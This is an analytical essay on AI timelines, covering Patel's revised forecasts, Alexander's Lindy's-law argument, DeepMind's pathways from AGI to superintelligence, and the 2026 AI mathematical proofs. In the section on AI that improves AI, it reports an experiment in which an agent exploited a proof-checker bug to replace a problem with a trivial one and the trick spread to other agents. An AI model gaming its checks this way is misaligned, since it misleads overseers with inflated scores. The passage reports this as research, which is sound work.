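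In a discussion on 24 November 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize Problems but "can't be my video editor". He did not describe a six-month trial, so this is an employer's judgement and not a measurement, but he has spent more time than most people trying to get models to do this job.

In the same discussion, he said that people master an unfamiliar video game faster than current AIs do. That claim is harder to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's results on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Commercial video games are much longer and messier, so he may still be right about most games.

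### Superintelligence by 2030

By mid-October 2026, Patel had told the economist Tyler Cowen that systems able to match people in all cognitive domains were "a couple years away", as quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). A month later, Patel (2026) explained his change of view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now thought that AI as good as the best humans at AI research was "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away". He expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow soon afterwards, "by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year".

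| When he said it | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | 2028, at even odds |
| June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person | 2032, at even odds |
| December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps late 2030 to late 2035 |
| December 2025 | AI can automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs | Within a decade or two |
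| November 2026 | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | A couple of years, possibly months |
| November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |

He gave no probability for the 2030 date. His standard is also a little lower than the usual one for superintelligence, because AI could meet it by only matching the best experts, though he expects AI to surpass them quickly.

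Some of Patel's evidence was that AI already speeds up AI research. He cited METR's study of Anthropic and the company's own report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. But progress in mathematics influenced him most. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Critics replied that models can prove things but don't ask deep questions or invent new fields. Patel accepted this but drew the opposite conclusion from it, because AI had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without those abilities.

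Patel thinks AI research will be even easier to automate than mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and a proof is often valuable mainly for the ideas it leads to. An AI company just wants a recipe that trains better models, and it can measure whether a recipe works. He argues that progress in deep learning has needed little new theory, and that much of it comes from persistence and connecting existing ideas. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

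Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel's estimate of how much automated researchers would speed up AI progress. Models already work about ten times as fast as people and don't stop at night or at weekends, so each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. Patel expects this to produce as much progress in one year as there was in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That sixfold speed-up is much smaller than the 50-fold increase in work per researcher, so the estimate allows for a lot of wasted effort and waiting for chips.

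He also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist now. A year earlier, he had treated the need for such environments as a sign that AGI was far off. If AI builds them, his objection about cost largely disappears. His other objection, that a worker's tasks change from day to day, remains because nobody can build an environment in advance for an unforeseen task.

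### The case against his new view

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work of building AGI, since a model will learn to game a badly chosen measure. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how fast it masters a new game. He also funded a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, of why pretraining improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better network designs did, and the data improved mainly because people filtered it better and generated more synthetic data. AI researchers can do both without expertise in any other field, so an automated AI researcher might be able to do them too.

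That study is about pretraining, though, and learning a job depends mostly on later training. In his December 2025 essay, Patel had quoted the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars companies spend paying doctors and other experts to write questions and example answers. An automated AI researcher could not replace those people so easily.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) also expects AI to be superhuman at some of the engineering within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but will not make models "dramatically different in nature". If learning on the job requires a different kind of model, faster engineering might not produce one. Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo debated the same question on Patel's podcast. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance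 that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

### Whether AI found the missing piece or went around it

Patel still says AI can't do most jobs because it learns poorly, and if his judgement of GPT-6 is right, nobody has solved this problem. But he now thinks AI can work around it for long enough to automate AI research, and that the automated researchers will then solve it. Kokotajlo made this argument in June 2025, and Patel had called it super implausible.

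He was right to drop that objection. It assumed that a system without a child's ability to learn could not solve a problem that had defeated experts for generations, and the mathematics of 2026 is a clear counterexample. But this shows only that such a discovery is possible. With a conjecture, it is already clear what counts as success, and a computer can check a result in hours or days. The natural test of whether an AI has learned a job over six months takes six months, however fast automated researchers can think. They would have to rely on quicker substitutes such as unfamiliar games, and GPT-6 Astra is already very good at some of those but still can't replace a video editor.

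People could tell if his new argument turned out to be wrong. He expects AI that is as generally capable as people within about a year of a system that can do AI research as well as the best humans. If a company builds such a system and Patel still needs a human to edit his videos well over a year later, then the attempt to get around AI's inability to learn on the job will have failed.

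## Scott Alexander's argument that a needed breakthrough may still be near

Patel expects AI to work around the ability it lacks. In his May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander instead answers people who say superintelligence needs a breakthrough by agreeing with them and asking how long breakthroughs usually take. Even if the field needs an advance as big as the transformer, he gives it a 25% chance of getting one within three years.

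### Lindy's law

Alexander relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that if all you know about a process is how long it has been going, your best guess is that it will go on for about as long again. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a companion essay from the same month, illustrates this with two geysers. You wouldn't expect to see the first erupt in the next hour if a sign said it last erupted 100,000 years ago, but you might well wait for the second if its sign said ten minutes ago.

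Suppose the last comparable advance came *a* years ago. On Alexander's version of the rule, the chance of waiting more than *t* years for the next one is *a*/(*a* + *t*). There is therefore a 25% chance that it comes within *a*/3 years and a 50% chance that it comes within *a* years. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2035. Deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, was sixteen years old, which gives a 25% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2042.

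The philosopher Toby Ord (2023) derives the formula in *The Lindy Effect*. He supposes that an event happens at a constant but unknown rate *k*. For a given *k*, the chance that nothing happens in *t* years is e^(−*kt*). If every rate between zero and some maximum *K* seemed equally likely at the start, the average of these chances is (1 − e^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*), which is very close to 1/(*Kt*) once *Kt* is large. Dividing the value for *a* + *t* years by the value for *a* years gives *a*/(*a* + *t*). A long wait is evidence that the rate was low all along, so the formula can hold even if the search is not getting any harder.

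The formula also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81. The mean wait is infinite. Ord points out that "as long again" can describe the median wait or the mean wait, but not both. Alexander uses the median, which is the more cautious choice, because if the mean remaining wait were nine years, the median would be only 3.7.

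### If superintelligence needs two breakthroughs

Hassabis said that AGI might need "one or two" big breakthroughs, and the forecast depends heavily on which. Suppose it needs two, each as big as the transformer, and separate groups look for them at the same time. If finding one doesn't change the odds of finding the other, the chance of having both within *t* years is (*t*/(9 + *t*))². That chance is 6% after three years, 25% after nine years (2035), and 50% after about 22 years (2048).

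Two breakthroughs take longer if nobody can start on one until they have the other. If the two waits are independent, the chance that both are over within *t* years is *t*/(*t* + 2*a*) − 2*a*² ln(1 + *t*/*a*)/(*t* + 2*a*)². With *a* = 9, this reaches 25% after about 12 years, in 2038, and 50% after about 28 years, in 2054.

Those last figures are probably a little pessimistic, because a quick first breakthrough would suggest that breakthroughs of this kind generally come quickly. On Ord's model, if one unknown rate governs both waits, the chance of completing the sequence by year *t* is again (*t*/(9 + *t*))², so the figures go back to 9 and 22 years.

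Alexander's conclusion that AGI could still come in the late 2020s therefore depends on the field needing only one more advance. If it needs two, AGI is unlikely to come in the late 2020s, though on most of these assumptions it still has an even chance of coming before 2050.

### Choosing which advance to count from

The choice of which past advance to count from matters even more, because the same formula gives very different dates for different starting points. Alexander starts with the transformer because sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually think the field went wrong with language models. He expects AGI to still use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too.

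| The needed advance is as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to reason at length (2024) | 2 years | Early 2027 | 2028 |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 2029 | 2035 |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 2031 | 2042 |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 2046 | 2085 |
| Nothing found since AI research began (1956) | 70 years | 2049 | 2096 |

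Someone who thinks the missing idea is unlike anything the field has found can use the bottom row and still expect a long wait, but they would need a reason to think the idea is so much bigger than the transformer.

A more basic objection is that one interval is very little evidence. The astrophysicist Richard Gott used the same formula on the Berlin Wall when he visited it in 1969. The wall was eight years old, so he gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves imagines a woman at her fiftieth birthday party. The formula gives her a one in three chance of living past 150. Her age only rules out lifespans shorter than 50 years, and the rest of a sensible forecast comes from what we already know about human lifespans. Caves concludes that the formula is right only for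 someone who knows of no relevant time scale.

We do know a little about the time scale of AI paradigms. On Alexander's list, the 43-year gap between multi-layer networks and deep learning was followed by gaps of 7, 5 and 2 years. In 2009, 42 years into that long gap, the formula would have given deep learning about a 2% chance of arriving within a year, and it arrived in 2010. This isn't a fair test by itself, because the formula is always most pessimistic just before a wait ends. Its median forecast is too short during the first half of any gap and too long during the second.

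Alexander mostly accepts this. He offers Lindy's law as the default for people who treat AI as a black box, and thinks anyone who understands the process should model it directly. For the transformer, the formula's 90% range runs from about six months to 171 years. That is too wide to be much of a forecast, but he only needs the early end of the range to be realistic.

### More researchers, harder problems and the delay before use

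Easy discoveries tend to come first, so the next paradigm may be harder to find than the last. Alexander replies that fields also attract more researchers over time, and that the two effects roughly cancel in practice. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI has begun to help with the research, he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait for the next paradigm.

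One could instead count research effort. Tom Davidson did something like this for AGI as a whole in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. His forecast depends on how much time, research labor and computation have already gone into the field without success. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the simplest version, in which each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and each failure lowers the estimate of that chance.

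If research effort had grown 20% a year since 2017 (an invented figure) and continued to do so, the field would match all its effort since 2017 in just over three more years. The median wait would then fall from nine years to about three. If each new paradigm also took proportionally more effort than the last, the median would return to nine. Alexander's "upper bound" therefore assumes that difficulty grows more slowly than effort, which may be true, but he doesn't show it.

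His dates are also for the *invention* of the new paradigm, and superintelligence would come later. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, which companies would not have to repeat because they already have the data centres. A one-year delay would move his 25% date from 2029 to 2030, and a five-year delay would move it to 2034.

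I think Alexander is right about the chips but too quick about the rest, because somebody also has to notice that the new method is better. The transformer's advantage was much smaller at small scale than at large scale, so a successor could look unremarkable for years. But this also means the next paradigm may already exist in a paper that few people have read.

### How much progress came from a few big inventions

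Counting the years between paradigms makes most sense if paradigms drive progress. Researchers have tried to measure how much they do by estimating how much less computing power a newer method needs to reach the same performance, but their estimates differ widely.

Anson Ho and colleagues compared 103 transformer models with 127 others in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated that the transformer was worth a 7.2-fold increase in computing power, with a 95% range from 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the field's efficiency gain over nine years, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. If so, without the transformer, the field might have reached the same efficiency about two years later through smaller improvements.

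In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion by experiment. They removed later improvements from small transformers one at a time and found that most had each saved less than half of the computing power. They also compared transformers at several sizes with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

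Extending these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM. Dividing the budget better between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and the other improvements counted add a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of that gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that rare changes of design interrupt long periods of small refinements, and that future progress may depend on finding new designs too.

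This contradicts the view of Genewein and colleagues that small changes accounted for most of the progress. But it rests on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. The gap might stop growing somewhere in between. The MIT group also did not test changes in data, which Epoch AI thinks explain much of the progress.

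Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* did test data, by training each year's public model recipe on each year's public text collection. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the study leaves out the gain from the transformer itself, the invention that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. The two results are fairly compatible, because a rare invention can bring a large gain while most of the gain in the years between such inventions may come from cleaning up the data.

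None of these studies covers advances that companies keep secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examined the smallest models that could reach a given benchmark score, and found that company-specific methods helped shrink them about as much as methods shared across the field. Any public list of landmark advances, including Alexander's, is therefore probably missing some.

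The MIT result has mixed implications for Alexander's argument. It supports the sceptics' view that big inventions matter, but the transformer became so valuable because companies kept scaling it up. If growth in computing power slowed in the 2030s, the benefits of the next invention might also come more slowly.

### Byrnes's sudden paradigm and Greenblatt's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, thinks language models will never become superintelligent. He also thinks whatever replaces them could go from unimpressive to superintelligent in two years or less, possibly within a single training run.

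His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as one general learning method repeated across about 100 million similar units. The design has to be fairly simple, because the genome has only about 25,000 genes and they must describe the rest of the body too. Yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how it works. Byrnes expects that once a system based on the same principles does anything impressive, superintelligence will need at most about 30 more person-years of research. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system.

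Byrnes expects the jump because a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, like AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Such a system would lack the head start that language models got from imitating human writing. Until nearly all its parts were in place, it would be worse than a language model at everything, and few people would pay attention to it. He sees no reason for a system that could reach human level on its own to stop there.

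Ryan Greenblatt replied that somebody will build a poor version of the new paradigm before anybody builds a good one. Companies could combine the poor version with language models, or run it very inefficiently in a huge data centre. He therefore expects AI to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. A simple core idea can also take a long time to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but they took many years to develop. Even in Go, he estimates that going from skilled human play to far beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times more computing. He expects the equivalent stage for AI in general to last between six months and a few years, and possibly a decade.

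Byrnes answered that imitation would hinder a brain-like learner, so combining the two would not help. He compared today's language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played fairly well until a different method overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that, if this comparison holds, language models would automate a lot of human work before the new paradigm arrived, so the world would already be different by then.

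AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found that sudden jumps in an existing trend have historically been quite rare, which favours Greenblatt's view. But the project deliberately excluded cases where something goes from not existing to existing, and Byrnes could say that his paradigm is one of those.

To show that money and fame don't guarantee a discovery, Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. He also predicted that language models would be only a helpful tool in the search for the next paradigm, much like earlier software. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the hypothesis makes it seem much more likely that a language model could find the next paradigm itself, or at least do a large share of the work.

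Alexander and Byrnes disagree mainly about what happens after the key discovery. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that the new paradigm would arrive in 5 to 25 years, or between 2030 and 2050. His range is close to Alexander's, even though Byrnes is as sure as anyone that language models are a dead end.

### When companies would start looking

Alexander also makes an argument that doesn't depend on Lindy's law. He thinks a new paradigm becomes useful when more computing power stops improving the old one's results. Language models still improve with scale, so the leading companies have little reason to bet on anything else. If scaling stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the companies try the alternatives they already have, after which progress would continue from where it left off.

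A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten noted that a company that trains a new model every couple of months gains little from one that keeps learning after release. The nine years without a successor to the transformer may partly reflect a lack of interest, which would make them weaker evidence that a successor is hard to find.

But "won't risk pursuing them" is too strong, because Google, Sutskever and LeCun are already looking for alternatives. Nothing they have produced is clearly ready to replace the current approach.

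A few months also seems too short. A single large training run can take that long, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, small tests can't reliably identify the method that will work best at full scale. A company with five candidates might need several full-scale runs to find the right one, and it might not be among the five. I would guess a year or two, which is still too short to support the claim that superintelligence must be far off.

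Alexander's companion essay gives the airspeed record as an example of progress that stalled. The record rose through three or four generations of engine, each taking over as the last reached its limit, until it stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Engineers might have raised it further, but no government or company wanted to pay for it. AI companies have much stronger reasons to keep going, so if they stall, it will more likely be because nobody has found a method that works.

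## Google DeepMind's account of the road from human-level AI to superintelligence

Alexander's argument and most of the forecasts so far are about reaching AGI. How long superintelligence would take to follow is a separate question. Genewein and colleagues, 14 researchers at Google DeepMind, took it up in *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026 and since revised. They ask how AI could improve once it reaches human level, whenever that happens. They assume that somebody will have made AI safe enough to use, which they admit is a big assumption.

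Google DeepMind's definitions of AGI and ASI are unusually far apart. It defines AGI as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks, while LEAP's definition requires AGI to beat a 90th-percentile professional. Google DeepMind's ASI has to outperform whole organisations of experts, so superintelligence in the usual sense lies somewhere between the two. Someone who shares the company's view of the technology but uses the usual definition of superintelligence should therefore expect a shorter gap after AGI.

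### Universal intelligence

Comparison with people stops being much help once AI is far above the human level. Genewein and colleagues therefore borrow a measure from two members of their own group, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It scores an agent by its average success across every task a computer could set, with more weight on the simpler ones:

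Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π), summed over every μ in *E*

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe.
- *V*(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
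- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Some weighting is necessary because an equal average over infinitely many environments is impossible. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test.

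Nobody can compute this score exactly, because it depends on *K*, which is uncomputable. To be sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop. You can still estimate the score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a test that samples random programs as environments, and the agents that its designers expected to be more intelligent scored higher.

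A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that with a suitable choice of language, any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, though almost all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of ordinary text, so the measure gives almost no weight to anything as complicated as running a company.

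Genewein and colleagues use the score mainly to argue that intelligence is a continuum with no natural stopping point at the human level. That argument doesn't depend much on the exact weights. But they say they don't use the score literally, which leaves them without a usable test of when AI has become superintelligent.

The theory also gives them a reason to think that current methods could make AI much more capable. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions that it expects to earn the most reward. Pretraining a huge model to predict text can be seen as a rough approximation of AIXI's prediction, and agent software and extra computation when the model is used might supply the planning.

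This argument assumes unlimited computing power, so it provides no basis for predicting when anything will happen. Simple approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each steady gain. AIXI also starts with no knowledge of our world, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car it was driving. Genewein and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data as the systems it is compared with.

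### Bigger models and more data

The first of Google DeepMind's four pathways is to keep scaling. Google DeepMind estimates that each year chips deliver 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result to a third. Together, these multiply "effective compute" about 11-fold a year, which the company rounds down to 10. Each further improvement of the same size takes a much larger increase in computing, so scaling gets steadily more expensive.

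Money is one limit, because spending that grows 2.5-fold a year is almost 100 times higher after five years. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, effective compute would still rise about 1,800-fold over five years, compared with 180,000-fold if all three continued. But algorithms might then improve more slowly too, since researchers need computing power to test them.

Data is another limit, because high-quality human text may run out later this decade. Models can generate more text, but training on their own output can make them worse. A more promising method is to have a model use a lot of computing power on each problem, keep the best answers, and train the next model on those. Simulations and agents' own experience can also provide data. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of data could slow progress but need not stop it.

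Google DeepMind's researchers accept the narrow claim discussed earlier, that scaling up pretraining alone will not produce AGI or ASI. Their example is chess, in which more computing power makes a program stronger, but even a very fast computer can't examine every line of play. Strong programs therefore need a good way to choose which moves to examine. The researchers likewise expect diminishing returns from bigger models unless people keep finding better methods.

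Genewein and colleagues think the current paradigm might evolve smoothly into AGI and beyond by adding more parts, as companies have already done with reasoning and tools. They also list faults that might require a more drastic change, such as confident false statements and models' inability to express how unsure they are. Newer models have improved on all of these faults, but nobody knows whether that will continue.

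### New paradigms

The second pathway by definition needs a discovery. Candidates include models that look things up in a large external memory, world models like those LeCun wants, and designs that handle long documents with less computation. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work a standard transformer does to compare its parts, but only doubles that work in some newer designs.

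Alexander put odds on a new paradigm, but Genewein and colleagues call predicting one "near impossible". One reason is that research tends to get harder over time. They cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

They reply that AI researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. They say the cost would stay the same, but the tenfold figure includes growth in spending, as they partly acknowledge. Without that growth, the increase would take about 23 months. That is still far less than half a century, though the extra researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

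A stronger reason to think a discovery is necessary is the hypothesis that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. Alexander Lerchner, one of the group, calls this the abstraction barrier. In the report's thought experiment, a model is trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. It seems "highly improbable" to them that such a model would develop general relativity.

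That is probably right, but it doesn't tell us much about what models lack, because no person of that time worked out general relativity either. It took many people more than two centuries, with new instruments and mathematics. A fairer test would give a large group of models laboratories and a lot of time. Hassabis's Einstein Test is also fairer, because a system that starts with the physics of 1911 has only the last step left to take.

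If the barrier is real, AI would have to learn new concepts from the physical world, where it can't speed up a chemical reaction or an animal's growth. The pace of laboratory science might then limit how soon superintelligence could arrive, however fast the computers were.

### AI that improves AI

The third pathway is recursive self-improvement. AI could write better training code, design better chips, or produce better data. Groups of agents could also become more efficient by specialising, and use the resources they saved to grow and specialise further.

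AlphaZero is a small example of how the loop works with data:

1. A neural network suggests promising moves.
2. A search looks several moves ahead and usually finds something better than the network's first choice.
3. Training adjusts the network to suggest what the search found.
4. The next search starts from better suggestions.

In principle, growth of this kind can be faster than exponential. If AI took a year to double in ability, then six months, then three, and so on, it would double infinitely many times in two years. No real system could do that, and Genewein and colleagues expect something to slow it down long before then. Even automated researchers have to wait for training runs to finish and for factories to make chips. AlphaZero's improvement eventually levelled off.

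This pathway can begin without a new discovery, since AI already helps to write research code and design chips. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to search for better programs, has found new algorithms. AlphaZero had a clear measure of success because the rules of chess determine who won, but most research has no such measure. In the revised version, Genewein and colleagues add this "Evaluation Problem" to their original list of six bottlenecks. If AI improves rapidly, the tests for it must improve just as quickly, and nobody knows how to make good tests of general ability above the human level.

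Google DeepMind's account describes an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A company whose automated researchers cheated in this way could see its scores rise for months without making any progress.

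*Grounded Scaling* (2026), a response to this literature, keeps the same four pathways but argues that agents need deterministic environments, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games. Such environments would make feedback more reliable, and the argument fits the rapid progress in coding and mathematics. But a bug in a deterministic checker gives the wrong answer every time, so determinism would not have prevented the cheating. It also helps little with work such as managing people, where the same action can have very different effects.

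### Large groups of agents

The fourth pathway matters most to the question of whether superintelligence needs a breakthrough, because it might require no further discovery once AGI exists. Suppose the first AGI is so expensive that its developer can run only 1,000 copies, and no individual model gets smarter. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, after five years the developer could run 100 million copies, or a million copies 100 times as fast. The copies could divide up problems as companies and research fields do, but with far better communication, since an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee.

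The main evidence is only an analogy with human organisations, which achieve things no individual could. Human groups benefit from having members who know different things, but copies of one model may share the same blind spots, in which case a million of them would make the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues note that today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, not from real specialisation. That gain is limited, because if a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, extra workers can't make the whole project more than ten times faster.

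Larger groups also need more coordination, chips and energy. The revised paper seems a little more cautious about this pathway than an earlier version, which said that large enough groups would likely be superhuman "in a fairly general sense". The revision changes that phrase to "at least in a quantitative sense", which could mean only that the groups would do more work than people can.

### Why the authors give no date

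Genewein and colleagues explain that AI makes research faster while research becomes harder, and that the outcome depends on the difference between two rates nobody can measure well. A modest error in one of them can change a forecast from acceleration to slowdown. Suppose that keeping up the pace of progress takes three times as much research effort each year (an invented figure). If AI increases the supply of effort 3.5-fold a year, after five years there is more than twice as much as needed. If it increases the supply 2.5-fold a year, there is only 40% of what is needed.

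Politics adds more uncertainty. A serious accident could lead governments to limit AI development, while economic and military competition would discourage them from doing so.

The authors give no specific date for ASI, but they write that the possibility of it "within the next decade or two cannot easily be dismissed". They think, with low confidence, that AI is less likely to stop at the human level than to either stall before AGI or progress fairly smoothly past it to weak superintelligence. Progress would stop at the human level only if several of the bottlenecks they describe were impossible to overcome. This makes the arrival of AGI harder to predict than the step from AGI to superintelligence, and a missing breakthrough would probably cause more delay before AGI than after it.

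If progress does continue, they think it will look more like a series of large changes than a single leap on the day AGI arrives. AI's abilities are uneven, so the first system to match people at everything will already be far ahead of them at many things. Fields will also change at different speeds. An AI might transform mathematics in months, while a new drug would still need trials in patients. Even if models stopped getting smarter, they could keep getting cheaper, and cheap cognitive work would change the economy by itself.

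Hassabis, who was running the company when the report came out, has made much more confident predictions than the report does, and about a more demanding kind of AGI. In February 2026 he suggested that AGI might arrive within five years, according to Machine Heart's *DeepMind Report Maps Four Paths from AGI to Superintelligence (ASI)*, and by October he expected it in late 2028 or 2029. His dates are consistent with the report, which says only that AGI may be possible within a decade or less. If his latest date and the report's view of the gap between AGI and superintelligence are both right, weak superintelligence in the early 2030s is a serious possibility.

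The paper's caution is reasonable given how little anyone knows about these rates, but it means almost no outcome could prove the paper wrong. Readers can more easily judge the paper by its list of open questions.

### Which questions have had an answer since June

None of the main questions has a full answer yet, but there is new evidence on several.

| Open question | Evidence since June 2026 | Status in December |
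|---|---|---|
| How much does AI speed up AI research? | METR's study of Anthropic's internal data | A partial answer, for one company |
| Can AI improve its own training data? | Patel and Han found that better data brought larger gains than better model recipes between 2019 and 2025 | The possible gains are large, but people did much of the work |
| How can anyone test general ability above the human level? | GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 within about six months of its release | Open, and more urgent |
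| How does a group's ability grow with its size? | The revised report still lists this as a task for researchers | Open |
| Can models trained on human writing go beyond human concepts? | AI-made proofs of long-standing conjectures | Disputed |

The proofs are the most interesting of these because they seem to count against the abstraction barrier. The revised report cites one of them, a method that Claude found for solving the logic problem 3-SAT faster than most experts thought possible. Someone who believes in the barrier can reply that Claude found a new way to use existing concepts. To settle the matter, they would have to say in advance how new an idea must be to count as a new concept. Genewein and colleagues do not provide such a test.

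## The mathematical proofs of 2026 as a test of what current methods can do

The abstraction barrier is a refined version of the common claim that language models can recombine what people have written but cannot originate ideas. This claim is hard to test because nearly every new idea uses old ones. But several people each tied it, or a similar one, to a particular mathematical problem, and in 2026 AI solved some of those problems.

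### The tests people named

In September 2024, Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that the company's AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). A year later, some of LEAP's panellists argued that AI would need entirely new architectures to solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems".

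Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at UCLA, gave a more careful view in March 2026. He told Patel that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to prove it, or a new connection found between two separate areas. He could imagine people with very powerful AI tools solving such a problem, but he doubted that a model could do it alone from a single prompt. He compared models to robots that repeatedly jump at a wall and fall, never grabbing a handhold from which to make the next jump. By mid-October, according to Mowshowitz, Tao thought the hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and might be solved in 2050.

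### OpenAI's October manuscripts

According to Understanding AI, a language model first solved a somewhat famous problem in May 2026, when OpenAI's AI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Four months later, in September, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the solution cost at least $15 million in computing, built on an approach that two human mathematicians had pioneered, and covers only fluids pushed by an outside force.

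On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on about one in eleven. People chose the problems but gave the model little help in solving them. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, and people have to check the rest. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because of a sign error.

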